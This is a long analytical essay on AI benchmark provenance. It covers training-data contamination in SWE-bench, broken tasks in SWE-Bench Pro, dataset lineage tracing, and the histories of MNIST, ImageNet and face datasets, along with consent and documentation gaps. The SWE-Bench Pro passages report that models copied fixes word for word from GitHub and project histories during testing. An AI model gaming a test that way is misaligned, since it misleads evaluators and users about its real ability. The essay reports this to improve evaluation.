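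OpenAI began to suspect memorisation when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It then used one model to question three others, each from a different company, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. This proves that their training data included some of the benchmark, but not how many points this added to each model's score. The best score had risen by six points, or only 30 tasks, in the previous six months, so exposure could in principle account for the whole increase. OpenAI's filter could not have prevented this exposure, because the tasks and their fixes were already public on GitHub.

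Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. A score on the 418 tasks alone would have replaced the range from 77.2% to 96.8% with a single number.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists Pro among the benchmarks that followed SWE-bench, together with versions for Java and for tasks that involve images. Pro's 731 public tasks come from 11 other software projects, so it contains none of SWE-bench's items. It does reuse SWE-bench's method of turning a project's past fixes and tests into tasks. Under W3C's narrower definition this is hardly derivation, and a graph of datasets would have no arrow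 between the two, but the method brought the same weaknesses to Pro.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the feature that the task asked for. One project's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of" and written tests that expected the wrong result. They later corrected the code and the tests, but Pro's makers had copied the uncorrected tests, so a system that did what the task asked would fail.

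OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been able to pass many of the broken tasks. Some were broken because their tests checked too little, which made them easier to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

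Two teams then tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro Verified collected 119 tasks that people had reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. It also blocked access to the solutions. These changes turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported the larger repair in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Most of them work at Scale AI, the company that maintains the original. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking tasks that automated audits had flagged. When an engineer revised a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the fix tried to solve the new version. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total.

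More than half of this figure consists of faults in the grading software or the test environment. Without those and a miscellaneous category, 212 tasks had faulty instructions or tests, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in the new version. Many apparent limits of the models had been faults in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every system had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

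During this work, one model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had passed. When the team blocked access, it passed only 237 of them. No record of a dataset's origins could have revealed the copying, because it happened during the test. The new version prevents this, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may still remember fixes from training.

Dan and colleagues' repairs don't automatically reach benchmarks built from Pro. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), also from October, describes a benchmark of how well systems write software tests. It merged 1,144 tasks from three sources, including all 731 original Pro tasks, and filtered them down to 619. Its own quality check removed 270 Pro tasks, and dropping tasks that were too easy then left 342 from Pro. The benchmark still uses the official tests to decide whether a solution is correct. If Dan and colleagues found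 a fault that the quality check missed, somebody has to apply the correction by hand.

### Contamination that training data inherits

Training sets can also be built from earlier datasets. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) studies a collection of 51,000 programming tasks assembled from three earlier collections, each built from the histories of real projects. To find out whether it overlaps with a benchmark, someone would have to trace the origins of all three earlier collections.

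Li and colleagues automated this kind of tracing to build their graph. They published an early version in *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform for comparing training datasets. In the later study, language models read each dataset's documentation, linked papers and blog posts. For each source, the models recorded how the dataset's makers had used it, which passage supported the link, and how certain the link was. The program deleted links to sources newer than the dataset, sent doubtful cases to human experts, and repeated the process for each source.

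Mathematics datasets had much deeper ancestries than general ones, with an average depth of 2.92 links against 1.05. The most reused mathematics datasets were MATH, with 19 direct descendants, and GSM8K, the set of school problems, with 14. Both also serve as benchmarks and have separate training and test questions. A link from GSM8K to a training dataset is therefore not evidence of contamination unless a check shows that the makers took test questions.

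The dataset Caco-1.3M inherited items from the Omni-Math benchmark through two parent datasets. Of the 4,406 Omni-Math items in this study, one parent contained 3,502 (79.48%), the other contained 2,554 (57.97%), and Caco-1.3M contained 1,672 (37.95%). These percentages are shares of the benchmark. The 1,672 items make up only about 0.13% of the roughly 1.3 million rows in Caco-1.3M.

A small example shows how the two percentages behave when datasets merge. Suppose one collection of 90,000 repair requests is clean, and another of 10,000 includes all 200 messages from the repairs test, which makes it 2% contaminated. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of rows in source *i* and *c<sub>i</sub>* the share of them that are benchmark items, the merged dataset's contamination is the weighted average

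$$c = \frac{\sum_i n_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{90{,}000 \times 0 + 10{,}000 \times 0.02}{100{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

provided that nobody removes duplicates or filters the result. The merger has diluted the contamination tenfold, yet a model trained on the merged dataset still sees every message in the test. To judge a score on the repairs test, a reader needs the second figure, the share of the *benchmark* that the model has seen. Dilution doesn't lower it. If the first collection had contained 100 of the same messages, *c* would rise to 0.3%, but the model would still have seen exactly 200 different messages.

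By the same reasoning, a simple merger of Caco-1.3M's two parents would have contained at least 79.48% of Omni-Math. Caco-1.3M's makers must have left out or reworded many of those items. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, so the 37.95% excludes reworded items and may understate the model's exposure.

They conclude that contamination "inevitably" flows downstream, but their results don't show this. For SciBench, a benchmark of college-level science problems, they trace paths to nine training datasets and report exact matches in only two. In the other seven, the items may have disappeared or may survive in different words, and neither the graph nor the exact matching can show which.

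### A translated benchmark and its ancestor

AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its makers translated part of XNLI, an earlier test of the same ability in 15 languages, into 16 African languages and kept the original English and French. Many models evaluated on AfriXNLI were trained on XNLI. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used three steps to check whether this caused a problem, without needing access to the training data.

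Ogunade first compared the texts and found that 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English items appear word for word in XNLI. AfriXNLI's documentation had already disclosed the connection, but the comparison confirmed it and showed which parts of XNLI the items came from. Ogunade then read what the makers of three models had written about their training. The makers of MiniLM and mDeBERTa reported using XNLI's development set, the part meant for tuning, while the makers of XLM-R-large didn't specify which parts of XNLI they had used. Ogunade then compared each model's accuracy on development and test items, because a model that has seen only the development items should do worse on the test items.

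| Model | English, development | English, test | Swahili, development | Swahili, test | 15 other African languages, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7% | 76.0% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 41.0% |
| mDeBERTa | 100% | 89.0% | 99.3% | 74.2% | 54.5% |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8% | 100% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 52.3% |

The first two models' scores dropped as expected. XLM-R-large's score didn't, and it answered all 600 English test items correctly, which suggests that it had trained on the test items too. Ogunade treats this as an inference because outsiders can't inspect the training data. The last column doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because the models may know English and Swahili better than Igbo or Shona.

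Ogunade responded by excluding English, French and Swahili from the rest of the study. The other 15 languages are still partly contaminated. The models were never trained on the Igbo sentences, for example, but they were trained on the same sentence pairs in English, with the answers. How much this helps depends on how well a model transfers what it learned in one language to another, and Ogunade had no comparable benchmark derived from different data to measure the effect against.

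### Case reports on both sides of a test

A benchmark and the system it tests can also draw on the same source, even when neither is built from the other. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studies programs that help doctors diagnose rare diseases. These programs compare a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public catalogue, and rank the diseases by how well they match. Researchers test the programs on patients from published case reports. But HPO's editors use the same reports to write the profiles, so a program may be matching a patient with a profile based on that patient's own case.

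HPO's editors record which publication supports each entry, and Ahmed and colleagues used these citations to measure the effect. They held back 991 cases from 154 publications for the main analysis and ranked the diseases for each patient using versions of HPO from before and after it first cited that patient's case report. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each patient whose correct disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The score rose from 0.26 before the citation to 0.84 after it. When they removed from the later version every entry that cited the patient's report, the score fell to 0.05.

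Deletion did not return the score to 0.26 because HPO had also changed in other ways, for instance by adding symptoms to competing diseases. The deletion was also severe, since it removed facts that other publications supported. In a stricter analysis that counted only entries with no other source, the patient's own report still raised the score by 0.37, less than half of the 0.79 in the main analysis. Ordinary growth of the catalogue doesn't explain the gain, because scores improved by only 0.002 for cases from publications of the same period that HPO had not newly cited.

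A doctor whose patient resembles a published case benefits from a program that draws on the publication, so the high score of 0.84 may be a fair guide to how well the program handles such patients. It is a poor guide to its performance on patients whose disease looks different from anything in the catalogue. To estimate that, an evaluator has to remove the evidence that came from the test patients' own reports, or use a version of HPO that predates the addition of those reports. Both methods depend on HPO's record of its sources.

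### Tracing lineage and scanning data

The usual alternative to tracing lineage is to scan the training data for the benchmark's items. A scan can establish that particular items are present, which a lineage graph can only suggest. An evaluator can then remove those items and recompute the score. Scanning also finds copies that nobody documented. If someone posted the repairs test on a forum and a web crawl picked it up, the crawl's documentation probably wouldn't mention it, and Li and colleagues' program can't recover a source that a dataset's makers left out or concealed.

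Scanning fails when the text has changed. A search for the English messages won't find the Spanish ones, and if someone has rewritten the messages, even a search in the right language may miss them. A scan for test items would also not have flagged the case reports behind the diagnosis programs, because the problem was in the documents that both sides had drawn from. A graph still connects a dataset to its ancestors after heavy rewriting. It can also show which upstream dataset first included the benchmark, so that the makers of that dataset can fix the problem once for everything built from it. Tracing also takes less work, since it requires reading a few documents per dataset instead of comparing millions of rows.

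Lineage produces false alarms, however, and the seven SciBench paths may be an example. Li and colleagues' graph is also unreliable when documentation says only that a dataset is "based on" another, because the language model then guesses the relation or records that the makers included the source unchanged. An auditor should therefore use the graph to decide where to look and then examine the data. Li and colleagues and Ogunade both worked in that order.

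For the leading commercial models, outsiders usually have neither the training data nor a full list of its sources, so they must look for signs of contamination in the models' behaviour, such as a gap between development and test scores or an ability to recite a benchmark's text. These signs can reveal contamination, but their absence doesn't rule it out, since a model may have learned from an item without being able to repeat it. A simpler option for the housing office is to test the vendor's system, without internet access, on messages that arrived after the vendor finished training it.

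## Reconstructing a benchmark's history after the fact

Many popular benchmarks predate datasheets, and some of their makers left only a few paragraphs about how they built them. Outsiders can still recover part of the missing history from the data, surviving software, and what the makers wrote or said at the time.

### Recovering lost steps

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994 to test programs that read images. Its makers took the digits from a larger collection published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then cropped, resized and centred them. They prepared 60,000 digits for training and 60,000 for testing, but released only 10,000 of the test digits. The other 50,000 and the record of the exact processing steps were later lost.

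Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to recover both. They worked from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper that Bottou had co-written and an unusual resizing routine in some old software. When they followed the published procedure, they got one zero too many and one eight too few. They then paired each of their images with the most similar one in MNIST, examined the worst pairs, adjusted their procedure and tried again. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed without reporting it. In the final version, only 147 of the 60,000 training images were shifted relative to the originals, each by one pixel.

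Because NIST had recorded who wrote each digit, Yadav and Bottou could also identify who wrote the test digits. Employees of the US Census Bureau, 48 in all, wrote 4,999 of the 10,000, and their neat handwriting causes few errors. A program's score therefore depends mostly on the other half, which high school students wrote. The 1994 description omits the fact that only 48 people wrote about half of the test.

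The recovered digits also provided a fresh test. A standard neural network misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The error rate may be higher on the recovered digits because researchers tuned their methods to the official ones over 25 years, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The ranking of methods stayed broadly the same, as it had on ImageNet.

Yadav and Bottou have an explanation for why rankings last longer than error rates. Suppose one system misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Taken separately, their error rates of 2% and 1.7% each have a margin of about 0.3 points, so the ranges overlap. But both systems read the same digits, so a comparison needs only the digits on which they differ. If *n*<sub>12</sub> is the number that only the first system misreads and *n*<sub>21</sub> the number that only the second misreads,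 the first is worse with 95% confidence when

$$n_{12}-n_{21} \;\ge\; 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$$

If the counts of such digits are 40 and 10, the left side is 30 and the right side is about 12. This conclusion would hold even if it were one of 4,545 comparisons on the same test. By contrast, the margin on the first system's own error rate grows to 0.5 points after only 50 experiments.

This reconstruction worked because NIST's original collection, some old code and one of the early participants were still available. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) rates MNIST as better documented than 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of forum posts, but describes some of MNIST's details as permanently lost.

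### What a genealogy adds

Yadav and Bottou reconstructed MNIST's provenance. Another kind of history covers why a dataset was made and the assumptions behind it. In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) call this a genealogy, a term they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how practices and ideas arise from particular historical conditions and relations of power.

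A provenance record for the repairs test would show that two clerks marked 200 January messages urgent or routine. Someone writing the test's genealogy would ask why the firm chose clerks rather than plumbers or tenants, and why it gave them only two categories. Perhaps there were two because the office's old paper form had a single box for "urgent" and nobody thought to question it.

Denton and colleagues built on a 2019 "archaeology" of datasets by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who drew attention to the insulting categories that ImageNet applied to people, such as "Bad Person". Denton and colleagues also wanted to explain how researchers come to take such a dataset for granted. They argue that as a dataset becomes part of daily routine, its users forget that its makers could have chosen differently. They had outlined this programme in *Bringing the People Back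 In* (2020). *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* lists the programme's four questions: how makers explain their decisions, what circumstances produced the benchmarks, how benchmarks gain authority, and what routines people follow when they collect and label data.

One study of ImageNet's history analysed 15 papers, talks, slide decks and articles. Ten were by ImageNet's makers or reported on them, and five were by others. None were by the people who labelled the pictures, mostly because hardly any such texts exist.

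According to these sources, ImageNet grew out of an abandoned project to find one picture for every concept in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, about the project, and Li decided to collect many pictures of each concept from the web instead. Senior colleagues advised against it, and funders rejected Li's proposals.

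Only about 10% of the pictures that search engines returned were correct, so somebody had to check them. Li's team first hired undergraduates, but a team member calculated that the work would take them 19 years. The team then considered having software do part of the work, but the labels would have been no better than the software of the time. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures. ImageNet grew to over 14 million pictures in about 20,000 categories, compared with 19,737 pictures in 20 categories for its main predecessor. In 2012, a neural network won ImageNet's annual competition by a wide margin, and much of AI research switched to similar methods.

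Denton and colleagues identify three themes in the texts. ImageNet's makers and their successors treated more data as a goal in itself. They assumed that what a picture shows is obvious and that everyone sees it the same way. They also wrote little about the labellers. ImageNet's makers did not report what the workers earned, which countries most of them came from, or anything else about their backgrounds.

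The second theme depends the most on interpretation. Part of the evidence is a talk in which Li read out a student's description of a picture seen for a fraction of a second, and joked that the student was "not special". This is thin evidence for a theory of vision. The team's own account suggests that cost and speed had at least as much to do with how they organised the labelling. The texts also can't show whether workers in different countries would have labelled the pictures differently, since testing that would require giving the same pictures to several groups and comparing their answers. In 2020, other researchers relabelled part of ImageNet with a more careful procedure that allowed several labels per picture, and they left about 3,500 pictures with no label. Their work shows that the original labels were faulty, but it doesn't show that the labellers' backgrounds caused the faults.

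### ImageNet after its release

People kept changing ImageNet long after its release. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, identified five official versions and at least four unofficial ones. ImageNet's makers made their largest revision in 2021, in response to criticism like Crawford and Paglen's. They removed 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people as potentially offensive and another 1,081, such as "epileptic", as not visual enough, which left 158.

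Luccioni and Crawford found that the revision left 25,593 pictures from the removed categories in the dataset under other labels. The remaining categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on a relationship that no photograph can show. Luccioni and Crawford call inferring a person's identity from a picture "automated essentialism", and they object to it mainly because it denies people the right to define themselves. It is also a problem for measurement, because a program's score on the "stranger" category means very little if nobody can tell from a picture whether someone is a stranger.

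Few developers adopted the revised version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular software library and found that only one had been trained on it, although 20 were newer than the revision. Of the others, 38 were trained on versions that Google or Microsoft had made internally, two on a reduced version, and 24 on the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers. As with the withdrawn face datasets, old copies stayed in circulation. Using different training versions doesn't change the tests later used to evaluate the models, but it makes the results harder to interpret, since one model may score higher than another because of its training data rather than its design.

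The version history also shows a risk of contamination. About 10% of the pictures in the 2021 version are extra copies of others, and the full dataset has no fixed test set. A developer who sets aside a random part of it for testing will therefore almost certainly test the model on some pictures it was trained on.

### Face datasets from 1976 to 2019

Raji and Fried applied historical methods to a whole field, surveying 133 face datasets and dividing them into periods at three turning points. In 1996 the US government created FERET, the first large face dataset available to researchers. LFW followed in 2007 and was the first to use pictures from the web. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace showed how well neural networks could recognise faces given enough training data.

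| Period | Datasets | Average number of pictures | Common sources | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | Photo shoots | Often recorded |
| 1996–2006 | 37 | 11,250 | Photo shoots, government files | Often recorded for photo shoots |
| 2007–2013 | 33 | 46,308 | The web, surveillance cameras | Often missing |
| From 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | Mostly the web | Often missing |

The counts by period add up to only 120, and Raji and Fried don't explain the difference. A single dataset of 50 million pictures also inflates the last period's average. Without that dataset, the average would still be about 1.5 million, so the growth is real.

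FERET's makers spent $6.5 million and held 15 photography sessions to get 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. At that scale, researchers could ask everyone for permission and record who took part, but they could no longer do either once they were collecting millions of pictures from the web. Even before then, researchers did not always get consent. In 1964, Woodrow Bledsoe used a book of police mugshots in the first known attempt at computer face recognition, and a government test in 2002 used photographs from Mexican visa applications.

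Raji and Fried argue from this history that evaluators should document much more, including where the pictures came from, whom they show, how the tested product handles privacy and where its users will deploy it. The history supports them. NIST's detailed records of its tests show that thorough documentation was feasible, and other makers sometimes gave one number of pictures on their website and another in their paper. Raji and Fried also describe what Amazon did after researchers found that its product worked poorly for some groups. Amazon retested the product with a stricter threshold for declaring a match than its police customers were using, a difference that a record of the threshold would have exposed.

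They also want people who improve face recognition to acknowledge that it began as a military and policing technology, because this origin shaped its data, tasks and measures. Bledsoe, for example, measured success by how many guesses the program needed to find the right face, as a share of all the faces in the mugshot book. Policing explains why he chose this measure, but it would suit a search through a family album just as well, so its fit for a new use has to be judged against that use.

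### Datasets built for audits

Some researchers responded to the gaps in older face datasets by building new ones for audits. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark and 86.2% of another. They then built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament, and a dermatologist decided on each person's skin type. Three commercial gender classifiers misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in the new benchmark, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

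The European portraits tended to be sharper, so picture quality might have caused the gap. Because Buolamwini and Gebru knew which parliament each portrait came from, they could repeat the analysis for South Africa alone, where members of both groups had similar portraits. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South African members. The comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as 10%, which is still far below 23.8%. Picture quality therefore can't explain the whole gap.

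The portraits came from government websites under permissive licences. Buolamwini and Gebru did not ask the politicians for consent to this use, and they say their work doesn't address mechanisms for consent.

The problem is more serious for CelebSET, which Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) describe in *Saving Face*. They took photographs of 80 celebrities from IMDB-WIKI, a large collection gathered from the web. The celebrities are split evenly into four groups by gender and skin colour, with 20 pictures of each person and so 400 per group. Microsoft's accuracy at guessing gender differed by only 0.25 percentage points between its best and worst groups, or one picture. Amazon's differed by 0.5 points, and that of Clarifai, which no earlier audit had tested, by 19.1. But Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, which earlier audits had not covered. Raji and colleagues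 suggest that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test.

Part of this may have other explanations in CelebSET's history. Lighter-skinned women in the dataset are 32 on average and darker-skinned men are 41, which could affect how well a program guesses age. CelebSET's pictures also come from IMDB-WIKI, which anyone can download, so a company may have trained its program on them. Raji and colleagues warn that this will eventually make CelebSET obsolete.

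The celebrities never agreed to appear in a face recognition benchmark, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Representing everyone equally also placed more of the burden on Black celebrities, because IMDB-WIKI has far fewer pictures of them. *Saving Face* reports that a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET as one of a white celebrity, but the paper's own counts imply it was about 11 times as likely. To discover whether a product fails a minority, auditors need pictures of that minority, but the easiest pictures to get are ones that nobody agreed to share for this purpose. *FHIBE*, an online article by a team at Sony AI, describes the same difficulty for developers, who could either use such datasets or not check for bias at all.

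The team's answer was the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025. Nature Asia reports that the team compared it with 27 existing datasets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that it has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, all of whom signed a consent form and earned at least their country's minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time, after which Sony releases a new version and tells users to delete the old one. The pictures cost about $308,500, and checks, legal advice and software cost another $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per picture, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project.

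Consent also affected what auditors can measure with FHIBE. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and participants had to pass a short English test. Under the terms, users may not predict a person's gender from the pictures or evaluate tools for law enforcement. Auditors therefore can't use FHIBE to repeat *Gender Shades* or to check police software, where mistakes could do some of the most harm. The test also changes slightly each time a participant withdraws, so scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

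The datasheet records problems that a later historian might have missed. Some participants may have submitted pictures they had taken from the web, which Sony's automated search could not reliably catch. Some people also have two identity numbers, one as the main subject of a picture and one as a companion. The datasheet describes these cases as rare, but its totals imply 147 people, or 7% of the people in the dataset. In a test of whether two pictures show the same person, the answer key could wrongly list two pictures of one of them as showing different people. Hutiri and Hoag therefore advise users to leave pictures that show two people out of such tests.

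### When a bad origin counts against a score

Suppose the firm behind the repairs test had copied the 200 messages without permission. The vendor's system would still have matched the clerks on 180 of them. A critic could accuse anyone who judges a benchmark by its history of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

Judging a benchmark by its history is not a fallacy when the history concerns how somebody sampled or labelled the items, because these steps are part of the measurement. It is like doubting a temperature reading because of how someone calibrated the thermometer. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the sources of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard benchmark for programs that classify measurements taken over time. One dataset comes from an experiment on whether airway pressure can reveal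 bleeding in pigs, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording. A high score is therefore no evidence that a program can detect bleeding. In 41 datasets, the test items were not independent of the training items, including one in which 67 of the 180 test items were exact copies of training items. The team could not fully check another 65 datasets because information was missing.

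Their audit also shows how easily a historical argument can go too far. They classify 52 of the 128 tasks as artificial, in some cases because the archive's curators replaced the original task. For example, other researchers had recorded people's gestures with a game controller to identify the users, and the curators turned this into a test of gesture recognition. Recognising gestures is still a practical problem, so the change of purpose doesn't make the task artificial. It is a reason to check whether the recordings suit the new task, as LFW's makers did when they relabelled their pictures.

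Other historical facts concern the rights of the people whose pictures or work went into a dataset. The celebrities in CelebSET did not consent to being included. That may be a good reason not to use the dataset, but it does not make Clarifai's gap of 19.1 points any smaller. ImageNet's makers showed in 2022 that developers can sometimes address such a concern without making a benchmark much less useful for measurement. They found 562,626 faces in the competition set's 1.4 million pictures and released a version that obscured them, in which models recognised objects almost as accurately as before.

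| Historical fact | What it means for scores | What it means for people's rights |
|---|---|---|
| 48 people wrote half of MNIST's test digits | The test covers few people's handwriting | Little |
| The celebrities in CelebSET did not consent | Nothing by itself | Researchers used their faces without permission |
| ImageNet's makers did not report the labellers' pay | Nothing by itself, though hurried work can cause errors | The workers may have earned too little |
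| FHIBE's participants had to pass an English test | The sample leaves out people who don't know English | Participants could read the consent form |

As the last two rows show, a single fact can matter in both ways, but each conclusion needs its own evidence. Someone who argues that low pay led to bad labels has to show that the labels are bad, and finding that they are good would not show that the pay was fair.

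An auditor can therefore believe a result from a dataset with a doubtful origin and still decide not to use the dataset again. Ignoring a published finding would not restore anyone's privacy, whereas each new use of the data may expose people further. Raji and colleagues add that auditors should meet the standards they expect of companies, and an auditor who uses pictures taken without consent has little standing to demand consent from a vendor. If the firm had copied the tenants' messages, the housing office could accept the score of 180, tell the firm to delete its copies, and ask tenants for permission before anyone built the next test.

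## How complete, accurate and useful the documentation is

If a benchmark's makers documented it well, outsiders would seldom have to reconstruct its history. The argument's second premise is that a record lets someone else check a score, and its third is that people can make such records accurate and usable without too much effort or expense. Testing these premises requires knowing whether people write the documentation, whether it is true, and whether it changes what readers do, since a firm could answer every question on a datasheet wrongly and a buyer could ignore a perfect one.

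### How much documentation exists

Complaints about missing documentation are not new. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues) cites a survey in which about 60% of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, but a quarter to a third did not label the columns.

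*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, and called for tools to make dataset documentation more consistent and complete. Some existing tools could generate documentation from source code, but model pages on the site mostly held finished models and configuration files rather than code.

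The largest recent count comes from *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026. Its system takes about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that draws on testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. The system matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and attaches a benchmark card to each result when one is available. Hofmann and colleagues' tool compiles these cards with language models. The system then calculates how many of 28 fields are filled in for each benchmark.

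The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields (10.7%). Every benchmark had a score and a description of the score type, so the typical one had almost nothing else.

The median completeness of about 10.7% is weaker evidence about benchmark makers than it seems, because completeness depends almost entirely on whether the system has a card for the benchmark. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, the 64 with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. A completeness of 93% is 26 fields out of 28, and no benchmark in the collection had the other two, a link to a plan registered in advance and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained. A benchmark with an excellent paper but no card counts as nearly undocumented. The system had cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median would be about 10.7% however well those 211 were documented.

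Missing information about individual results is a more serious problem. To repeat a test, an evaluator needs at least the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. For benchmarks that test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, *Evaluation Cards* also checks for the plan and limits of the evaluation. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric (48,698 of 50,461).

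Developers documented their scores less completely than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers had filled in none. Some developers may have published their settings in places the repository doesn't cover, so the real gap could be smaller.

Outside confirmation is also rare. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a difference of 71 problems. Mistakes in matching names may explain some disagreements. The system reports scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on another benchmark,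 but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions and decides when it stops. After spending an afternoon on the reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. A datasheet cannot explain such differences, because the data may be identical and the tests run differently.

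They then checked how much the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks disclose about the tests. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older, static sets of questions. An auditor read each paper and its public code repository and scored its disclosure 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories.

| What the paper discloses | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
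| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold category does not pull the agent average down, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it does. By their table, the average without it would be 0.36. The biggest shortfall is in cost, which none of the eight agent papers disclosed.

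A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and some scores look inconsistent. The papers for SWE-bench and AgentBench gave similar details about model settings and left out similar ones, but SWE-bench got 0.5 and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training. SWE-bench's paper also reported training costs but got 0 because it left out the cost of running the test. If MBPP had also got 0, the static average would be 0.59 instead of 0.66, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

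Twelve famous papers are also not a random sample, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge. *AGENT-O* (2026) scored a larger group of 279 papers on AI agents in healthcare and got a mean of 63.7 out of 100. Most of these papers are not about benchmarks, and the scoring scheme is different, so the averages aren't comparable. Within this group, information about evaluation was incomplete in 25.8% of the papers to which it applied, while information about provenance and reproducibility was incomplete in 78.1%. Researchers seem much more willing to describe how they tested a system than to record what someone else would need to check the test.

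### Whether the documentation is accurate

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions in the 12 papers but no false statements. They compared the papers with a checklist and not with the data, so they would have missed most false statements.

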